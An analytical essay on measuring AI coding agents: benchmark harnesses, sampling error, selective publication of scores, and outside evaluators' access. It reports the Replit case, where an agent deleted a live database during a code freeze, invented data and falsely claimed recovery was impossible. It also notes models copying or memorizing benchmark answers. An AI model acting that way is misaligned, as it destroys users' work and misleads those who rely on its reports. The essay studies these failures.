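Programmers use agents so much that the agents are unlikely to be mostly useless. METR reported in February 2026 that Claude Code alone wrote about 4% of commits (saved code changes) on GitHub. Anthropic finds that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, whose products depend on that code working.

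The programmers' refusal to work without AI for METR's $50 an hour is also good evidence that AI is useful, since giving up money is more persuasive than a survey answer. But it doesn't show that they would let AI work unattended. Likewise, the share of code that AI writes at a laboratory doesn't show how much of it an engineer read, corrected or tested first. By OpenAI's October estimate, agents completed fewer than half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

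The amount of code produced is a poor measure of its value. Becker and colleagues cite earlier field studies in which AI raised the number of lines, commits or pull requests by 14% to 51%. In their own trial, programmers with AI wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take, but the tasks took 19% longer than without AI. Some of the earlier studies assigned AI at random, so they could establish that AI caused the extra output, but not that the output was useful, because AI code can be wordier and a programmer can split one change into several.

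Acceptance rates are closer to what an employer cares about, but they can give a misleading comparison between agents and people if one group proposes easier changes. Suppose agents propose 90 easy changes and 10 hard ones, while people propose 50 of each. Maintainers accept 80% of the agents' easy changes and 90% of the people's, and 30% of the agents' hard changes and 40% of the people's. The agents do worse on both kinds of change, but their overall acceptance rate is 75%, compared with 65% for people, only because more of their changes are easy.

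The same problem affects counts of later defects and reverts (changes that a team undoes). If teams give agents code that hardly anyone uses, faults will take longer to surface. Agent-written code is also newer on average, so a fair comparison has to follow every change for the same length of time. A reviewer has usually checked a merged change, so its later record reflects the reviewer's work as much as the agent's. If agents send maintainers many more changes to read, reviews may become less thorough, which could raise the defect rate of human-written code too.

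METR describes data from broad deployment as plentiful, cheap and wide in coverage, but hard to interpret because of selection effects. A company could avoid some of these effects by randomly assigning similar tickets to agents and people, then counting how many of the resulting changes are reverted over the next six months. To learn about unattended work, it would also have to deploy some of the agents' changes without human review, which few companies would want to do just for an experiment.

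### How long agents run without intervention

In early 2026 Anthropic published data on how people supervise Claude Code. A turn begins when the user sends a message and ends when the agent stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, according to Latent Space. Only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes, according to an Anthropic figure quoted by Ftrain.

CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that the longest turns nearly doubled in length in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Because the increase was smooth across model releases, Anthropic suspects that models could already work alone for longer than people let them. These figures may therefore understate what agents can do.

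They also shouldn't be compared with METR's time horizons, which were around five hours for a leading model at the time, because those measure how long tasks take humans. In METR's tests, agents have no user to ask and can't damage anything real, while agents at work stop to ask questions and users interrupt them.

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that new users interrupt the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without approval more often. Anthropic attributes this pattern to beginners approving each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong.

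If interruptions were independent, an experienced user would get through ten turns without interrupting 39% of the time (0.91^10), compared with 60% for a beginner. Real interruptions probably cluster in difficult sessions, so both figures are likely too low. Some interruptions add information rather than correct a mistake. Still, a user has to be watching the agent to interrupt one turn in eleven, and nobody is watching when it runs overnight.

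Much of what companies call deployment is therefore supervised work in short stretches. But the interruption data cover only interactive use and leave out jobs that another program starts on a schedule. Those jobs are the most likely to run unattended, so the share of unattended work could be considerably larger than in these data.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, an online community for software company founders, was building a web app on Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs code. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* recounts that he had worked with the agent for nine days before telling it to freeze the code. He later came back to the project and found the database gone.

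Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). By Lemkin's account in SFist (2025), the agent also produced false reports and made-up user data, and told Lemkin that recovery was impossible.

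That last claim was wrong. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback function that restores earlier versions of a project, including its database, and Replit did recover the data. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's report, the loss could have become permanent even though the data was recoverable.

The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model produces an explanation after the fact the same way it produces any other answer. It is more useful to know that the agent could delete live data during a freeze, because the freeze was an instruction in a conversation and nothing in the software enforced it.

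Even if the agent had built every feature Lemkin asked for over the nine days, its perfect success rate would not have shown whether it would obey an instruction to leave things alone, such as a code freeze. Leaving the code unchanged is the correct result during a freeze, but an agent that does so on a benchmark such as SWE-bench fails every task, so these benchmarks can't reward such restraint.

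The number of publicly reported failures doesn't show whether agents are dangerous or safe. If people run N jobs, a share p of them end in a serious failure, and the public hears about a share r of those failures, the expected number of reports is N × p × r. If one failure in ten becomes public, ten reports could come from ten million jobs with a failure rate of one in 100,000, or from 100,000 jobs with a failure rate of one in 1,000. Nobody knows N or r well enough to work out p.

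The share that becomes public also depends on the kind of failure. Lemkin posted screenshots of a spectacular one to a large audience. If the subscription company's agent overcharged 30 customers by a few dollars each, the company might refund them quietly or never notice. A collection of incidents will therefore overrepresent dramatic failures, such as deleted databases, relative to small ones, such as wrong invoices.

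Evaluators can still use incidents to decide what to test. For example, they could give several agents a copy of a live database and a half-finished job during a code freeze, then count how often each agent changes the data in a thousand runs. Unlike a collection of news stories, this test would give a failure rate, though only for that situation.

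## Why does one model get different scores, and which are published?

Any success rate depends on how the evaluator set up the test. In June 2026 Anthropic reported 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, according to The Decoder. Cursor got 87.1% from the same model with internet access and 73.0% without it. All three figures may be accurate, because companies test with different harnesses, effort settings and limits. A developer announcing a model must choose which of its results to publish.

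### The harness

CAIS ran several models on SWE-Bench Pro in Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a command line. It also ran OpenAI's models in Codex, OpenAI's own harness:

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not tested | 53.4% |
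| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not tested | 51.6% |

When CAIS ran both models in Terminus-2, a plain harness, Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points. In the developers' own figures, GPT-5.4 leads by 4.3 points. CAIS had blocked access to GitHub, which may have lowered the scores it measured, but Opus 4.6 still scored higher in the CAIS test than in Anthropic's report.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found an even larger effect on SWE-bench Verified in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. In their own simple harness, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks and DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4%. In R2E-Gym, the harness DeepSWE-preview was trained in, the two models were almost level, at 34.9% and 34.4%.

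In February 2026 Epoch AI overhauled its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified. Models it tested again scored significantly higher, and its main graph now leaves out the earlier results. Because Epoch AI changed several things at once, the harness may not account for all of the increase. Anyone who compared a January score with a March score could have attributed a gain to the model when it came from the testing software.

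Epoch AI considers the harness the biggest influence on agents' scores. It reports that switching harnesses changed GPT-5's result on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Dan and colleagues found smaller effects when they ran three newer models in three harnesses on SWE-Bench Pro V2. The gap between a model's best and worst scores was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling.

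These results conflict less than they seem to. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness, which left little room for variation, and Inkling, the weakest of the three, varied most. Epoch AI also says that harnesses matter most for weaker models. A strong agent can probably solve easy tasks with any reasonable set of tools, although the cost may differ. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

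### Effort, limits and hardware

Most new models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before acting. Aggarwal and colleagues changed this setting while keeping the model and harness fixed. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 91.6% on OSWorld at both low and medium effort. On OSWorld 2.0, its score rose from 35.3% at low effort to 59.9% at medium. High effort added only 0.2 points over medium and cost 72% more.

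More reasoning can save time. An older model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, rose from 33.6% to 57.6% on OSWorld when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to medium, and it finished in about half the time. At low effort, it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations.

The highest effort setting may be impractical for ordinary work. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first of 74 on its intelligence index, but at maximum effort the model took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 per task, making it the most expensive of the 73 models with a listed cost.

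Time limits affect some agents much more than others. Dan and colleagues stopped every attempt after 50 minutes and graded whatever patch existed. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit on 78 tasks but still passed 65 of them. The other 13 account for about 40% of its failures, and some might have passed with more time.

Terminal-Bench now allows eight hours per task, and leading models rarely run out of time. Claude Sonnet 5 still hit output length limits, and the organizers had not turned on a setting that permits longer outputs. It used 21.6 billion tokens in the full test, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. A company running an agent overnight can usually give it eight hours, so a score from a test with a 50-minute limit may understate how well the agent would do.

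The computer that runs the test also affects the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource settings. Under the strictest setting, the system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended memory. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of tasks under that setting and 0.5% under the setting with no limit.

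Raising the limit to three times the recommended level removed most of these errors but didn't significantly raise the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose faster than the errors fell, because agents could now use methods that needed a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models first installed a large collection of Python packages, which exhausted the memory under a tight limit. Others coded the mathematics themselves and needed much less memory. The score differed by 6 points between the strictest and loosest settings.

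On SWE-bench, giving agents five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being skeptical of leads under 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

Several other choices can change a score:

- **The connection to the model.** MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported a difference of 23 points on τ-bench between its own interface and a standard one. Epoch AI found that some hosting companies cut off answers or returned errors, which count as failures unless the evaluator repeats the task.
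- **Randomness.** DeepSWE-preview scored 31.4% at its recommended setting and 20.4% when Bjarnason and colleagues made it choose the most likely token.
- **Attempts.** In R2E-Gym, the same model solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt and 52.9% at least once in five.
- **The tasks included.** OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for some models because of technical problems. Epoch AI leaves out 16 and calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and probably by far less.
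- **Repairs.** Fixing the faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised scores by up to 12 points. As *Benchmarks as Software* reports, it hardly changed the ranking of the 19 agents.

### Sampling error

Scores also vary by chance. If a benchmark's N tasks are a random sample of similar tasks and an agent scores S, the standard error is:

SE = √(S(1 − S)/N)

The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the standard error. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.8 points and the margin is ±3.5 points. For a score of 90% on 51 tasks, the standard error is 4.2 points and the margin is ±8.2 points. On the smaller test, an agent that scores 86% could easily be as good as one that scores 94%.

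Luck enters in two ways, through what the agent happens to do on each attempt and through which tasks the benchmark happens to contain. If pᵢ is the agent's chance of passing task i, the two parts add up exactly:

S(1 − S) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The first part is zero for an agent that always passes the same tasks, and the second is zero for one that has the same chance of passing each task.

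To measure how much an agent's score varies between runs, Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. An agent's best and worst runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. Always choosing the most likely token did not remove the variation.

Devstral-2's scores in the simple harness had a standard deviation of 1.1 points across runs. Its average of 63.5% had a standard error of 2.2 points, so only about a quarter of the variance came from luck between runs. Averaging many runs would reduce the margin of error from ±4.2 points to about ±3.6, and only more tasks could reduce it much further. Such margins don't account for the difference between the benchmark's tasks and a company's own.

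If two agents attempt the same tasks, the difference between their scores can be more precise than it would appear from their separate margins. Suppose that, out of *N* tasks, agent A alone solves *a* and agent B alone solves *b*. The difference between their scores is (*a* − *b*)/*N*, with a standard error of roughly √(*a* + *b*)/*N*. GLM-5.3 solved 15 tasks only in the harness mini-swe-agent and 21 only in Pi, so Pi's lead was 6/642, or 0.9 points, with a margin of ±1.8. This calculation requires task-by-task results, which a table of percentages doesn't contain.

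### The Hard split of SWE-Bench Pro V2

The choice of tasks can reverse a ranking even when the difference is too large to be chance. Gemini 3.8 Flash is 1.7 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2 but 29.4 points behind on the 51 tasks of the Hard split. Dan and colleagues' percentages imply roughly these numbers of failures:

| Agent | Full set | Hard split | Failures among 51 Hard tasks | Failures among the other 591 |
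|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% | 1 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% | 5 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% | 21 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.2% | 88.2% | 6 | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 92.4% | 86.3% | 7 | 42 |

Sonnet 5 fails three times as many of the supposedly easier tasks as Gemini does, probably because of how the researchers built the Hard split. A task qualified for it only if at least two of five model families failed the task, so tasks that only one family failed were left out. Some of Sonnet 5's failures may be on such tasks, and others may come from its heavy use of tokens under a 50-minute limit.

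A user can work out which agent is better for a given mix of tasks. Let w be the share of tasks that resemble the Hard split. Gemini scores about 98.0% on the other tasks and Sonnet 5 about 93.6%, so the two agents are equally good when:

58.8w + 98.0(1 − w) = 88.2w + 93.6(1 − w)

This gives w ≈ 13%. Hard tasks make up 8% of the full set, so Gemini scores higher on it. If hard tasks made up 20% of the subscription company's tickets, Sonnet 5 would be the better choice.

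The calculation compares complete agents rather than models alone, because Sonnet 5 ran in Claude Code and Gemini ran in mini-swe-agent, which stops any command after 30 seconds. Choosing tasks that agents failed in the past tends to make the agents look worse than they are, since an unlucky failure makes a task more likely to be chosen. Gemini might score slightly higher on a fresh set of runs, but bad luck is unlikely to explain 21 failures out of 51.

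### Do benchmarks agree with each other?

A developer's choice of which benchmarks to publish matters more if the benchmarks measure different abilities. Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank AI models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

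If scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 would mean that two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

These correlations probably overstate how well benchmarks agree about current models. Some of the data go back to 2019, and almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one. That agreement doesn't help a user choose between two models released in the same month. Some pairs of benchmarks also share as few as five models, and with that few, two unrelated benchmarks would show a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time.

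Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for patterns across many benchmarks. A single factor, on which every benchmark has a positive weight, accounts for about half the variation in scores. Models that score high on a second, much weaker factor tend to do well on agentic tests such as OSWorld and poorly on video and advanced mathematics. Anthropic made the five models that scored highest on this factor, hence the name. The second factor is only borderline significant, and the analysis had to fill in many missing scores.

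The article offers two explanations for the large common factor. Models may have one deep ability that improves everything they do, or they may have separate abilities that developers improve at the same time because customers want them all. The second factor is some evidence for separate abilities, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become equally exceptional at mathematics, but the article describes this evidence as weak.

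If there is one deep ability, a model with better benchmark scores should also be better at unattended work that no benchmark covers, such as noticing that a billing ticket contradicts the company's terms. If the abilities are separate, that skill will improve only if developers work on it. Testing models on an unusual task would help settle the question, but outsiders can't tell which tasks are unusual because they don't know what developers have trained their models to do.

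Two benchmarks can rank agents in the same order and still give very different success rates. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first, followed by GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. On Real-SWE, which uses private company code, only the last two swap places, so the rank correlation is 0.8. But Fable 5.1's success rate is 99.1% on the first benchmark and 38.8% on the second. A general index can help a company decide which agents to try, but not whether the best one is reliable enough to work unattended.

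### The best of ten results

Publishing only the best result raises the published score even if every test is run honestly. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, and their scores vary by chance around the same average. If Φ(x) is the probability that one score is less than x standard deviations above the average, then the probability that all ten scores are below that level is Φ(x)¹⁰. This is 50% when Φ(x) = 0.933, which gives x = 1.5. The best of ten is therefore typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 27 is about 2 standard deviations above it.

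Bjarnason and colleagues' data match this closely. Devstral-2's best run scored 65.0%, 1.4 standard deviations above its average. Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% in R2E-Gym, and its best run scored 26.4%, 1.8 standard deviations higher. A developer who published that run would report a score 2.5 points above average without having improved the model.

When the versions really differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. If their true quality has a standard deviation of t and the test's noise has a standard deviation of s, the highest of ten scores is about 1.54√(t² + s²) above the average. On a second test, the winner should keep t²/(t² + s²) of that lead, or half if t and s are equal. Testing several versions and releasing the best is a sensible way to develop a product, but the developer should test the winner again before publishing its score.

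### Chatbot Arena in 2025

The best-documented case involves chatbots rather than agents. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena, users type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million of these contests and found that the organizers let a few companies test many models privately and withdraw scores they did not want to publish. Meta had 27 models in private testing in one month before it released Llama 4.

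If all 27 variants had been equally good, the highest score would still have been about two standard deviations above the average. They presumably weren't equally good, so some of the top variant's lead would have been real. Singh and colleagues used simulations and tests with their own models to show that choosing the best variant raises a company's rating.

They also found that private testing and frequent appearances gave the large companies more data. Google received an estimated 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. Training on this data can improve a model's ranking without relying on luck. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model may have improved more at pleasing Arena's voters than at other work.

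Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than its rivals. Their recommendations include a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time. But they see good reasons for some private testing, and think some of the problems may have built up gradually through concessions to large companies.

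### Release tables in 2026

Developers have even more choice when they compile a new model's results table, because they can select whole benchmarks. If two equally good models each have an even chance of winning on any of 20 unrelated benchmarks, each has a more than 99% chance of winning on at least five. Either developer could publish only five wins and appear to lead everywhere. Real benchmarks are correlated, which makes this harder for a clearly worse model, but it is still easy when two models are close.

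Some published scores come from benchmarks that nobody outside the company can run. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 gave a score of 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and did not describe the tasks. If the test had 200 tasks, each score would have a margin of error of about six points. Anthropic likewise compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its own earlier model on an internal coding test, and Cursor promoted Composer 2.5 with results on its own CursorBench.

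Companies have good reasons to write their own tests. They can keep the tasks out of training data, and they know which jobs their customers give their agents. An internal test may therefore be better than a public one for deciding whether a new model is an improvement. But the company chooses the tasks, the grader and the comparison, so the score is hard for outsiders to interpret without a description of all three.

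A developer can also choose which version of a model to put in the table. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but that Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone. In R&D World's table of figures from June, the earlier Mythos 5 scores 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Fable 5 scores 84.3%. Fable scores lower because its safeguards sometimes hand a task over to Claude Opus 4.8. The lower figure is the relevant one for most customers.

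OpenAI reported 83.4% for GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark, running it in Codex. Fable 5 leads by 0.9 points, which is less than one task if version 2.1 has the same 89 tasks as version 2.0. Anthropic found that memory limits alone could change a score on version 2.0 by 6 points, so these figures are not a good reason to prefer either model.

Safeguards also affected scores on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. Vellum reports that Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% and Fable 5 scored 17.1%, with Fable 5 getting zero on tasks where its safeguards intervened. Counting those tasks as failures makes sense for a customer who needs the work done, but some of the apparent gain in ability could come from fewer interventions.

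A comparison table can include only models that have already been released, so even an accurate one can be out of date within weeks. Anthropic's table of 9 November compares Fable 5.2 with GPT-6 Astra, but by early December OpenAI's newest model was GPT-6.2 Astra.

Developers disclose some of these problems. In its GPT-5.5 announcement, OpenAI attached a note to the SWE-Bench Pro scores about evidence that models had memorized answers. Anthropic said in its Opus 4.7 announcement that its checks had flagged memorization on some tasks in three versions of SWE-bench. Ganhotra complains that the companies keep publishing the scores anyway. The notes are useful, but a headline or sales presentation that repeats the percentage will often leave them out.

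### Selection and intent

OpenAI had good reasons to withdraw its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026. It had estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and Scale AI, which created the benchmark, later repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, although not all of those were broken. The timing also suited OpenAI, which could make readers suspect it of dropping the test because it was losing. In June, Anthropic had reported scores of 80.3% for Fable 5 and 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

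The episode shows why selection and intent need different evidence. A company that had several results or tests to choose from and published only some of them was selective. Showing that it intended to mislead would require evidence of why it made that choice, such as internal messages or a long record of dropping tests only when it was behind.

Many choices have ordinary explanations. Once every leading model solves a task, the task can no longer distinguish between them. Terminal-Bench publicly removed eight tasks from its latest version, two because the newest models always solved them and the others for reasons such as published solutions. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies helped pay for the leaderboard's tests, and an Anthropic employee designed its method for setting resource limits, but Terminal-Bench openly acknowledges both.

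Even Epoch AI, which has no model to sell, uses the highest score in its general index when it has results from several effort settings or hosting companies, because it wants to measure the most a model can do. That score would be a misleading forecast for a user who can't afford the best setting.

Developers also publish results that don't flatter them. Anthropic reported 69.2% for Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, which is below both of Cursor's figures. It also reported 85.0% for Mythos 5 on OSWorld-Verified, after reporting 85.4% for the earlier Mythos Preview. That drop is too small to mean much, and Anthropic had changed its harness, but a company determined to show progress on every test could have omitted this one.

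Epoch AI compared the scores developers reported on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, with scores it measured itself. Most matched closely, which suggests that systematic exaggeration is rare. But GPQA needs no harness or test computer, so developers have fewer ways to raise a score on it than on an agent benchmark. The comparison also covered only results that developers chose to publish.

Selection can also make agents look worse. The article on Claudiness suggests that benchmarks on which the best models do badly may attract more attention. A researcher who finds that agents solve 95% of ordinary invoicing tasks may get less notice than one who reports a score of 8%. Designers who keep only the tasks that agents fail also lower the scores. A company that read only about the newest and hardest benchmarks could therefore underestimate how well agents do simple jobs.

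Ganhotra wants audit results published with every score. These would help readers judge the score, but they wouldn't reveal the results a developer left out. To reveal those, developers would have to name their benchmarks and settings before testing a model and then publish every score, including those of versions they didn't release.

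## What does independent evaluation add, and where does it fall short?

An evaluation can be independent in who writes the tasks, who runs the agent, who pays, and who may publish the results. Many headline scores are independent only in who wrote the tasks. Scale AI created SWE-Bench Pro, for example, but OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 on it and decided to publish the result. Cognition runs other companies' models on FrontierCode, but it also designed the benchmark and has its own model on the list. OpenAI and Anthropic helped pay for Terminal-Bench's leaderboard, while Gray Swan pays for its own public tests. The right to publish matters most when evaluators work inside a company, which may be able to remove parts of their report.

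An outside tester has no reason to give one company's model better tools, and an evaluator who can publish freely doesn't have to leave out a bad result. But neither kind of independence fixes hidden tests that reject correct work.

### One harness for every model

The CAIS dashboard runs every model in Terminus-2, the harness that offers only a command line. Each task gets eight processors, 16 GB of memory and up to 100 minutes. Differences in memory or tools therefore can't explain a gap between two models' scores, although one model may still suit the harness better.

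CAIS's scores for three OpenAI models in both Terminus-2 and Codex make it possible to split the gap between its results and OpenAI's into two parts:

| Model | OpenAI's figure minus CAIS's Terminus-2 score | Part that disappears in Codex | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.2 points | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 16.1 points | 12.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 15.0 points | 14.7 | 0.3 |

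The harness accounts for most of the difference. The rest could be due to chance or to CAIS's block on GitHub. In CAIS's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.3 points above Anthropic's figure and Opus 4.5 scored 0.2 below it. If Codex is used for OpenAI's models and Terminus-2 for Anthropic's, the developers' five published figures are on average only 0.8 points higher than CAIS's. Five models from two companies are a small sample, but they give little reason to think the developers exaggerated.

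Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean getting the best performance out of a model. An outside evaluator with a plain harness may do this badly and make the model look weaker than it is. CAIS found that GPT-5 scored 25 points lower with the Terminus-2 harness than with Codex. A company that plans to use Codex would learn more from OpenAI's figure, but CAIS's is more useful to one building its own simple harness.

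### Logs, version numbers and repeated runs

Epoch AI also uses a common harness, but it now includes some results from Claude Code and Codex. Its log viewer shows the full prompt, which tells the agent not to change the project's tests. Without that instruction, an agent might rename a function throughout the project, including in the tests, and then fail because the hidden tests use the old name.

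Epoch AI numbers each version of its test and notes whether a change should affect earlier scores, so readers can tell which scores are comparable. This is much harder with figures from several companies' announcements. Version 2.0.0, a major upgrade on 12 February 2026, raised scores. A day later, Epoch AI fixed an error in how it counted the reasoning tokens of Google's models and noted that the fix should not change any existing result.

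It also checks some of its own choices, including leaving out 16 tasks. When it recalculated GPT-5 Mini's result on the official leaderboard without those tasks, the score fell from 59.9% to 59.8%.

Readers can't tell from logs and version numbers whether an agent would repeat its successes. They need results from repeated runs, like those in Princeton's reliability tracker. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) also links to τ-bench scores that exclude the faulty airline tasks. Few developers include either kind of result in their announcements, though both would help someone decide whether to let an agent handle refunds alone.

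### Replacing SWE-Bench Pro

An evaluator that combines several benchmarks into an index can also drop one that has stopped working. In mid-June 2026, Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its Coding Agent Index because some models had copied solutions from the projects' later history, and replaced it with DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes the effect on the ranking.

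Removing SWE-Bench Pro from the index raised GPT-5.5 in Codex from 65 points to 76, though the model had not changed. That put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73, and just behind Claude Fable 5, which came first with 77. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests in the index. Removing the test probably made the ranking fairer, because an agent that works out its own solutions is at a disadvantage when its rivals can copy theirs.

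Artificial Analysis's score of 31 is also far below the 58.6% that Anthropic listed for GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Pro in June. Artificial Analysis may have used different tasks or limits, and the gap is large enough to be a reason to find out why the scores differ before relying on either. Independent scores can also be wrong or unrepresentative, and the two audits of DeepSWE disagreed widely about how many of its passes were undeserved.

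### Ganhotra's audit trail

Ganhotra wants "no leaderboard without an audit trail", meaning that every score should come with a record of the benchmark's known problems. He imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganizes a team around the model. The presentation doesn't mention that the model may have memorized some answers or that some tests check for requirements that weren't in the task description.

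The trail would have five parts. For SWE-bench Verified, published findings already supply much of the content:

| Part of the trail | What it could report for SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Manual review | Engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks and kept 500. A later audit of 138 found serious faults in 82. |
| Hidden requirements | The tests for one task import a function, `get_annotation`, that the issue never mentions. |
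| Leakage | Three models reproduced reference fixes or exact details of some tasks. |
| Remaining uncertainty | OpenAI's audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. |
| Second score | The success rate on the 418 tasks with no identified serious fault. |

Nobody outside OpenAI can fill in the last row because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published its findings without labelling the individual tasks. An agent with a score of 80.9% passed about 404 of the 500 tasks. If it failed all 82 faulty ones, it passed 97% of the rest. If it passed all 82, perhaps because it had memorized the answers, it passed only 77% of the rest. A list of the 82 faulty tasks would show which figure is closer to the truth.

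Auditing takes a lot of skilled labour. OpenAI had five software engineers review each of the 286 suspicious tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Software can do some of this work. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent that inspects tasks one at a time for problems such as undeclared software requirements. But about a third of GPT-5's flags in the audit of τ-bench were false alarms, so people would still have to make the final decisions.

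Publishing the hidden requirements also lets developers train models on them. That does little harm on SWE-bench, where the reference fixes are already public, but it could ruin a private benchmark. The owner of a private benchmark could instead publish how it writes and grades tasks, how many tasks had each kind of fault, and a few retired examples.

Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks, such as the Expert-SWE test in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement. An audit trail for such a test would be better than a bare percentage, but the company would write both the trail and the test. An outsider would need access to the company's tasks and logs to check the trail.

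### Access agreements in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave some outside evaluators access, mainly to examine the safety of their models and internal systems, not to verify coding scores.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company says it is granting this access because it can't publish everything, since some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors or competitors. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and work in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but can't veto their conclusions.

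OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project on whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and reward hacking.

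| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | METR publishes its results, with no veto for Anthropic | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
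| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on internal-only models | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |

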